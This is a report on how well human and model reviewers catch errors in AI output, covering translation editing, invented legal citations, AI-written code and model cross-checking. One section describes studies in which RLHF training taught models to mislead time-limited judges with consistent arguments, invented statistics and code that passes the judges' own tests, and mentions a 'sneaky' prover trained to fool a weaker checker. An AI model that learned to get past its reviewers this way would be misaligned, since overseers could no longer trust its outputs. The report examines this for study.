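An office that starts using a language model usually keeps its existing review steps. A partner reads the brief, an editor reads the translation, and a second programmer reads the code. These steps were designed for human authors and work partly because of what reviewers know about people.

### What reviewers know about a human author

Someone who checks a colleague's work has four kinds of help:

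- They know where people usually slip. A partner checks the filing deadline because tired associates get dates wrong.
- Careless work often looks careless. A brief full of typing errors is a warning to check the arguments too.
- The author has a record. An editor reads a new translator's work line by line and skims the work of someone who has been reliable for ten years.
- The author can answer questions. A programmer who can't explain why a line is there probably hasn't thought about it.

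Reviewers' knowledge of common human mistakes is still useful on short verbal questions, where models often give the same wrong answers as people. Spelling mistakes and other signs of carelessness are almost useless, because a model spells its invented sentences as well as its true ones. A model's track record is a weaker guide than a person's. The developer may replace the model next month, and Kelly and colleagues found that failure on one question barely predicted failure on a close variant. Asking the model about its work still helps. Claude models usually disclosed that they had seen leaked answers when Anthropic asked them directly. But the person who submits a model's work may not be able to explain it.

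Code reviewers report adjusting to these differences. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about code changes written by people and by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI's changes less. When reviewing AI-written changes, respondents gave less weight to the author's record and more to the expertise of whoever had prompted the model. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They were also more likely to check AI-written code by rewriting part of it themselves. These answers are self-reports and may not match what reviewers do. If they are accurate, each check of AI-written code takes longer because the reviewer has to make up for knowing less about the author.

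### Errors that fool the reviewer too

If a model mistranslates the same idioms that people do, an editor who always checks idioms will look at the sentences that contain those errors. The editor may still miss some of them, because an idiom that misleads translators will mislead some editors too.

Both effects show up in a simple calculation. Suppose a text has 100 hard phrases, which half of all people misread, and 100 easy ones, which a tenth misread. Two systems each make 60 errors. The humanlike system makes 50 on the hard phrases and 10 on the easy ones, while the other makes 30 on each kind. Assume an editor misses an error whenever they would have misread the phrase themselves.

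| What the editor reads | Humanlike errors missed | Evenly spread errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 26 of 60 (43%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Only the hard phrases | 35 of 60 (58%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Model errors that resemble human ones are easier to locate but harder to recognize. In the burden formula, the resemblance raises s, the share of errors in the part someone examines, but lowers d, the detection rate. Humanlike errors are therefore preferable when an editor has time for only half the text, but worse when the editor reads all of it.

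### Two generations of machine translation

Translation editors have already experienced this kind of change. Google's older statistical system often left words untranslated or made grammatical errors. The neural system Google launched in 2016 wrote much more natural sentences.

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared how students edited translations from a statistical system and from Google's neural system. In a 2014 study, 43 students in Japan had edited the statistical system's translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs. Yamada later had 28 similar students edit the neural system's translation of the same text.

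| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors before editing | 31 | 10 |
| Share corrected by the average student | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left after editing | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Perceived effort (translating from scratch = 100) | 75 | 79 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's errors but left fewer than half as many in the text. Their correction rate would have had to fall to 31% to cancel the gain. They also changed less of the neural text, but the small difference in perceived effort wasn't statistically significant.

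Yamada didn't measure time. In a timed experiment, student translators edited neural output significantly faster than they translated from scratch only when the text was specialized, but editing took less mental effort with general texts too. The improvement Yamada found in the raw translations also appeared with other texts and another language pair. In *Post-editing neural machine translation versus phrase-based machine translation for English–Chinese* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019), nine raters preferred the neural translations to the phrase-based ones for both a simple text and a more complex one.

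Yamada attributes the lower correction rate to students missing the kinds of errors they make themselves. When the students translated a text on their own, their most common error was distorting the meaning, and the neural system's errors followed much the same pattern. The statistical system had also made many errors that students found easy to see. The neural system mistranslated a sentence saying that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" as saying that he moved to that company. The translation read naturally, and most students left it unchanged. That sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors that remained after editing.

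But the same sentence had also been one of the two worst for students editing the statistical translation. The neural system may have stopped making the errors that students could catch, leaving those that had always been hard to catch. The students' English may also have been weaker than the system's. Yamada cites a report that neural systems could score 900 or more on a standard English test, on which these students averaged about 800.

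The text also had only ten major errors, so a single awkward sentence can change the correction rate substantially, and in the conclusion Yamada treats the difference between the two rates as not significant. Students also noticed some of the errors they failed to correct. In another sentence, where Jobs was "credited" as a producer, many saw that the translation was wrong but replaced it with a different mistake.

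The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better system can leave fewer errors after review even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. It provides only suggestive evidence about why they catch a smaller share. Both systems predate today's language models, and professional editors might do better than students.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers misread cases and overlook later rulings, but they rarely invent cases, as language models do. An invented case is therefore an unusual error for a law office, but it is one of the easiest to expose. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free lookup tool, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a developer version that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations.

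Courts still find invented cases in legal filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

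The decline may be smaller than it looks. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the database as of October 10. The database had grown by about 150 cases in six weeks, more than the 117 listed for the whole quarter, so some of the additions probably belong to earlier quarters. On the other hand, AI use was growing. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use in other people's filings grew similarly, fake citations per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the number of cases.

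Nobody knows how often existing review catches model errors. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists only cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a colleague removed before filing.

Many of the people who file invented cases have no reviewer. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 came from people representing themselves. But 587 involved lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by October.

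One reason review misses model errors is misplaced trust. Melendez (2026), in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, describes an Alabama lawyer who cited nonexistent cases, promised a court not to do it again, and then cited more. Lawyers may especially trust tools made for their profession, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI legal research tools.

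Some lawyers may not realize that they are relying on a model. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Old review habits probably contribute too. A partner reading an associate's brief checks whether each case supports the argument but assumes that the case exists, which was nearly always safe before language models. Scientific publishing seems to have the same gap. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented ones. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, even though anyone can look up a reference.

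Looking up a citation takes little time. If a lookup takes one minute and correcting an invented case that reaches a court takes 20 hours, lookups are worthwhile under the burden formula when more than about one citation in 1,200 is invented. An office only has to add this step to its existing procedure.

Looking up citations doesn't catch the other errors in a brief. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem of invented citations showed "no sign of abating". *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the court also said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A real case cited for a point it doesn't support will pass a lookup, and Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may miss it too. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models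 sometimes made concessions the client didn't need to make, an error that only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

Lawyers make these subtler mistakes too, so reviewers already look for them. But this requires reading the cited case or knowing the client's position, so checking a model's brief takes as long as checking an associate's.

### What reviewers miss in AI-written code

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before merging. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had made to open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a human reviewer.

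A fairer comparison, within the same projects, doesn't show the neglect of AI-written code that these figures suggest. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when they reviewed AI-written code.

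Reviewers can still miss problems when they discuss code more. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents are more likely than people to write new code for something the project can already do. This makes software harder to maintain, because someone who fixes one copy may not know about the other. Yet reviewers expressed fewer negative emotions about the agents' work. The researchers call this a blind spot, and think that reviewers check whether the code works but not whether it repeats existing code. But tone is a poor measure of what reviewers notice, since a reviewer may see the duplication and not be angry about it because a program wrote the code.

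*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran an automated quality checker on merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. Most of the problems it found were design weaknesses. Bugs were less common but often severe.

Later repairs give a rough idea of how many bugs escape review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 2.8%. Evidence from one large company suggests a smaller difference. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall. The researchers call the bug-fix result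 suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the AI-written change.

Neither study can show whether reviewers are worse at spotting a model's bugs, because if agents' code has more bugs, reviewers will miss more of them even if they catch the same share. Experiments that plant errors test this more directly. In one by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labeling the author as human or AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

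Labels have affected reviewers in other experiments. In one that Rahman and colleagues also cite, 28 students checked code more thoroughly, and did it better, when they knew that a model had written it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of AI-written security fixes. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. A label could therefore lead a reviewer who trusts human authors more to make a worse choice, although the experiment measured preferences and not missed bugs.

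### How people react to easy and hard failures

Review practice also assumes that people adjust their trust as they see an author's mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

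Participants who had seen one failure bid an average of 27 cents for a try, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. Bids therefore fell by only about a fifth between one failure and five. If the tool kept succeeding 90% of the time, a try would be worth 45 cents, and at 50% it would be worth 25 cents, a drop of more than two fifths. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill, which could explain some of the caution after a single failure.

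The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a person who can draw a complex diagram can normally draw a simple one. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter more to users than resemblance to people. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what calculators can do, even though calculators are nothing like people.

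Nobody in this experiment had to find an error, so it is evidence about how much people would use a tool, not about what they would catch. Reviewers, too, can manage an unfamiliar kind of error once they know about it. For example, a lawyer who has heard that models invent cases can look for invented ones. The effort a check takes seems to matter at least as much as whether the error is humanlike.

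| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike** | Two swapped digits in a payroll total. Existing reconciliation catches them. | A misread phrase in a translation, or a real case cited for the wrong point. Reviewers know to look, but may be fooled themselves. |
| **Not humanlike** | An invented court case. A lookup exposes it, but the office has to add that step. | A symptom in a consultation summary that the patient never mentioned. The doctor has to compare the summary with the notes to find it. |

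## Whether the remaining errors are harder to catch

Yamada's translation students corrected a smaller share of the newer system's major errors than of the older system's. Skeptics expect the same pattern with language models. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the usual worry, that people catch obvious hallucinations but miss false answers that sound convincing. At least three causes could lower the detection rate as models improve, and their consequences differ.

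### Three causes of falling detection

Errors that are easy to catch may disappear first. If a model stops making arithmetic slips but still misreads contracts, the errors left for its reviewer are harder to catch on average, even though no individual error has become harder to catch.

Better writing may also remove warning signs. When two paragraphs of a report give different dates for the same meeting, a reader knows that at least one is wrong. A model that writes consistently will repeat the wrong date in both places, and the reader loses that clue.

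Finally, training may favor errors that people accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. Raters can reward only what looks right to them. Suppose a model can give two wrong answers to a question, and raters approve the first 20% of the time and the second 70%. Training will make the second answer more common, even if the model is wrong as often as before.

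The table uses invented numbers to compare these effects. Reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors. They catch 50% of subtle errors in the first two rows and 20% in the last.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 | 77 (77%) | 23 |
| New model, each error as easy to catch as before | 20 | 30 | 34 (68%) | 16 |
| New model, subtle errors better hidden | 20 | 30 | 25 (50%) | 25 |

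In the second row, the detection rate falls, but so does the number of missed errors. That number must fall whenever the new model makes only some of the old model's errors, each error is as easy to catch as before, and reviewers check the same number of outputs just as carefully. Losing the easy errors therefore can't by itself cancel the benefit of a better model. That would require individual errors to become harder to catch, or the model to make new errors that are harder to catch.

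### Wrong answers in place of evasive ones

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, the newest from 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA and twelve from the open BLOOM project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda. The researchers put each question in 15 different wordings and classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question.

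Larger models with more training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Reviewers don't have to detect an evasive answer, so this shift gave them more errors to catch.

The researchers then asked people, most of them not experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. Futurism reports that participants misjudged them 10% to 40% of the time. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems and to a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. In the other tasks, there was no level of difficulty at which they were clearly this reliable. Participants could recognize hard questions, but they didn't reject answers to them more often.

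The results also suggest that easy errors don't always disappear first. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. An error on an easy question can be hard to catch because nobody expects it. Zhou and colleagues describe users who have seen a model add 50-digit numbers and then find that it fails on 3913 + 92. Having seen it add the larger numbers, a user might not have checked the small sum.

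This study's main results on human judgment compare questions of different difficulty, not older models with newer ones. The study therefore doesn't establish that people catch fewer of the errors that better models make, though readers often take it as evidence of this. The models also worked without tools or long reasoning, so their errors may be unlike those of current systems.

### Judges with three minutes to decide

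In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared people's judgments of the same models before and after training on approval. They used two small 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs.

For the passages, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering saw a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

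The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward imitated people's judgments of arguments about these passages, and the other imitated users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Increase in the share missed |
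|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 1.6 times |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 1.5 times |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 1.6 times |

These percentages cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the disappearance of easy questions can't explain the rise. On the passages, people who guessed between the two answers would have accepted about half of the wrong ones, so the judges did worse than guessing after the models were trained. By the break-even condition, the models' error rates would have had to fall by 33% to 38% to keep the number of missed errors level, but their accuracy barely improved.

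The judges worked just as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics about the economics of academic publishing.

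Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all of the student's tests. In one example, the student rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

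In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to this study. They reviewed its code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead the people who provide it.

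The percentages are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary commercial training does, but better evidence of how well people with little time catch errors once a model has, for whatever reason, learned to get past their checks. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. If that holds more widely, the problem should be smaller in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers directly, than in work that only a person can judge.

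To settle the question, an experiment could give the same reviewers errors from several generations of models and measure how often they catch the errors from each generation. Yamada's comparison comes close, but it covers only two translation systems and one text. Published experiments like this with recent language models seem to be rare. The more systematic evidence comes from studies that use models as the reviewers.

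### Fifteen models checking one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), led by a different Zhou, is the most thorough of these studies. It used 15 models, each of which wrote answers and checked the answers of all 15. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 reasoning problems. The checking model received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the right answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

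Models checking answers rejected wrong ones less often when a stronger model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Because it let through 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's, Qwen3-32B would have to make about 61% fewer errors for the same number to get through. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. Checkers accepted right answers at high rates whoever wrote them, so the lower rejection rates weren't part of a general loss of accuracy.

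Harder problems alone probably don't explain the lower rejection rates for stronger models' errors. The researchers compared rejection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, which largely rules out that explanation. When they sorted all the problems by difficulty, they also found no consistent link between difficulty and the rejection of wrong answers. The exceptions were two reasoning models that rejected wrong answers more often on easier problems, but even they rejected fewer of the stronger models' errors.

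One of the problems illustrates another possibility. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the solver must find the chance that the sum of their numbers is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime (25 chances in 36) or if both pick 2 (1 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

- Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer.
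- GPT-4o forgot that both could pick 2. Every later step followed from that mistake, and it answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's work.

The checker could have solved the problem itself, but it went along with a well-organized argument instead. To see whether this was typical, the researchers had another model search 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers. These surface errors were less common in solutions from stronger models. This could be because easy errors disappeared or because the remaining errors had fewer warning signs, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

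The stronger models were usually still more accurate after checking, but by a smaller margin. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B gave correct answers 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference was 2.5 points. Across whole subjects, checking mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy before checking would therefore overestimate the stronger one's advantage after checking, but would usually still be right to choose it.

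### From model checkers to human reviewers

People and models seem to rely on some of the same clues. Wen's judges and Qwen2.5-72B both found it easy to reject an argument that contradicted itself. *Critical or Compliant* (2025) tested human readers and models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that both detected contradictions and invented facts more easily, and had the most trouble with omissions, where a necessary premise is missing. A doctor checking a summary for a missing symptom faces the same difficulty.

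But these model checkers had only the problem and the solution. A lawyer can open the cited case, a programmer can run the code, and an expert may remember a fact that settles the matter. People also have weaknesses the experiment didn't measure, such as fatigue after two hours of reading. A checking model may have learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages as the model that wrote the answer, although a human reviewer can share common misconceptions too.

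For these reasons, the direction of the result probably also holds for people who judge a solution by reading it. But the size of the fall, from 68% to 17%, is weak evidence of how much a human reviewer would catch, particularly one who consults outside evidence.

### Using models to help the reviewer

The optimists' best reply is that the reviewer's tools improve along with the model. A person who can't find the flaw in a long argument may still recognize it once someone points it out. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early demonstration from 2022, in which Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. If detection rose from 40% to 60%, for example, reviewers would miss a third fewer flaws. In 2024, OpenAI applied the same idea to code with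 CriticGPT.

Another approach changes how the model writes its answers. The same paper describes work by Kirchner and colleagues in which one model learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check, while a "sneaky" version learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. On school mathematics problems, this training produced solutions that were easier to check but somewhat less accurate than those from training for correctness alone. By contrast, a model's visible reasoning may become less useful to overseers if models solve more problems without writing out their steps.

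The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* compares models directly with experts at finding flaws. Experts marked and explained the errors in its long solutions, which cover medicine, law, programming and other fields. The table gives the share of flawed items in which the best model, or the human comparison, identified the flaw the experts had noted.

| Material | Best model | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
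| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| The same, but with the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about US law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The medical comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because a single clinician had to match notes that several clinicians had contributed to. Another model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favored some styles of explanation. Even so, the margins are large enough to suggest that a doctor or programmer working alone would often benefit from a model's critique.

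Such help is weakest in the third row, where an argument reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning. Both models and people often missed the flaw in these arguments. This would matter more to a reader who wants to reuse the reasoning than to one who needs only the verdict.

### How much two model reviewers find

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer from another company finds errors that the original model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean, a mix of code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then reviewed the items, as did Opus 4.6 in a new session without the conversation that had produced them.

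| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair of reviews found a third more errors than two reviews by Opus 4.6, but it wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 items where the comparison with GPT-5.4 was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. Part of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer on these items, rather than from using two different models.

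There were still 65 planted errors that neither model found. If their misses had been independent, we would expect about 54, so when one model missed an error, the other was more likely to miss it too. GPT-5.4 was much better at finding factual errors than missing functions. When it also saw the original request, it found 58% of the factual errors and 21% of the missing functions.

Using these reviews also takes human time. Only about 30% of each model's findings matched a planted error, so a person would have to check more than three findings for every match. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real defects that were already there. The reviewers' severity labels help only to a limited extent in choosing which findings to check. Reviewers from other companies labeled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

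The exact figures are uncertain. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Opus 4.6 found 56 errors in the run shown above but only 37 and 29 in two other runs. Song also had AI tools write much of the analysis, and found during an audit that some records of the Opus reviews couldn't be verified.

### Instructions that change what a model notices

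Which errors model reviewers catch depends heavily on what people ask them to look for. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026), two older open models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when told to verify the manuscript's claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any case where the text had reversed a trend.

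*Critical or Compliant* found a larger effect for omissions. With a general prompt, the judging model detected 31% of missing premises. A prompt that listed the possible types of flaw raised this to 79%, while the share of sound arguments the model wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then wrongly flagged half of the sound arguments. An organization that wants to catch omissions should therefore give the reviewer a list of flaw types and measure false alarms as well as detections.

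Some errors are still hard for current models to catch. *M-GATE* (2026) asked 53 models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in many languages, and 29 of them did no better than chance even at their best settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models were more likely to accept an ungrammatical sentence than to reject a grammatical one. The designers appear to have selected sentences that models found hard, so models should catch errors in ordinary text more reliably. Still, the result suggests that a model may not catch a mistake in someone else's writing even if it seldom makes that mistake itself.

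### Errors that strong models share

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Song cites, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

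*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found the same thing on a smaller scale. The models got nearly all the questions right, but those from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest ones. Errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities or keeping up with changing scientific knowledge. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data may be one reason, though they couldn't test this.

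Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a person checks only the answers on which they disagree. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about one question, and sometimes their wrong answers would differ, so the person would still check it. If both are instead wrong on six questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, between three and four errors go unchecked. The person would also see fewer disagreements and might take this as a sign of quality.

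Stronger checkers don't always solve this problem. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at checking the strongest models' answers, because both missed most of the errors. In another test, 93.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers were right, compared with 95.4% of those GPT-4o accepted, so the error rate was about a quarter lower after checking.

All this limits how far model assistance can offset a fall in human detection, but imperfect assistance can still help. In the example at the start of the report, 20 errors per 1,000 outputs escaped with either model once detection had fallen to 50%. If an AI reviewer found 40% of the errors that the person missed with the newer model, and the person confirmed them, only 12 would escape. The benefit depends on the share of the person's missed errors that the AI reviewer finds, which is likely to be lower than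 its detection rate for errors in general.

### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can also reject a correct answer. In one problem from *Variation in Verification*, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The answer is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the color Alice moved. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, as the checker, rejected its solution. GPT-4o noted the six balls and the two favorable ones but still decided that the answer should be 1/5.

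Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a checker whose own solution is wrong will reject a correct one. This kind of mistake became more common on harder problems. GPT-4o's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

People make the same mistake when the model knows more than they do. *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* used trained students and a fine-tuned model to classify text messages from a program that helps people stop smoking. The students and the model disagreed on 15% of the test messages, and an expert reviewed those cases. The students were right and the model wrong in 55% of them, and the reverse was true in 39%. Per 1,000 messages, always accepting the students' label would correct roughly 80 of the model's errors and introduce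 roughly 60 new ones. Because the expert reviewed only disagreements, the study did not detect errors that the students and the model shared.

The answer key may be wrong on difficult work. If the physicist who wrote it dropped a minus sign, a grader who trusts it will reject a model's correct answer.

Wrong rejections become more important as models improve, because there are more right answers to reject. Let v be the share of right outputs that a reviewer rejects. Among N outputs, the reviewer catches N·e·d errors and rejects N·(1 − e)·v right answers. If every rejection of a right answer put an error in its place, review would do more harm than good to accuracy when

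e < v / (v + d)

The next table is based on the assumptions that reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs and catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 18 |
| 4% | 60% | 24 | 19 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 20 |

In the last row, the reviewer rejects four correct outputs for every error they catch. This is the worst case, because a rejection often leads only to a second look that confirms the original answer. An organization can also require reviewers to show what is wrong before they change anything, which would prevent many false corrections but make each rejection take longer.

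## Studies that measured the review work itself

A few studies measure hours, the share of output that someone would have to read, or the quality of the work after people have finished with it. The main source on hours is *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. Professionals reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and experts took about 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Suppose the model succeeds with probability w and a professional redoes the task whenever it fails. Ignoring the model's short running time, the average task then takes

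109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

Using the model saves time once its success rate, w, is above 109/404, or about 27%. But even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.7 times faster, because an expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task, compared with 404 minutes doing it without the model.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this with OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that leaves out review. With review and repairs, the paper's own estimate for GPT-5 is a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times. The estimate assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that a good model's work takes as long to review as a bad one's.

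### How much of a financial document someone must check

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how far the review share could fall in six kinds of document work common in regulated finance. They were extracting fixed fields from fund terms, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under a regulation, summarizing a filing and comparing several filings. Ahuja ran each workflow three times on models from four families, in three configurations:

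- Plain: the model does the task.
- Governed: the model also cites a source passage and states its confidence for each element, and declines if the document doesn't support an answer.
- Verified: the model does all of this, then rereads its output against the source and corrects it.

The runs produced 5,093 scored elements, such as a fee or a name match. Ahuja calculated how much a reviewer would have to read, starting with the elements with the lowest confidence, to keep the remaining errors to 1% of all elements. As in the triage procedure described earlier, Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and applied it to the other half.

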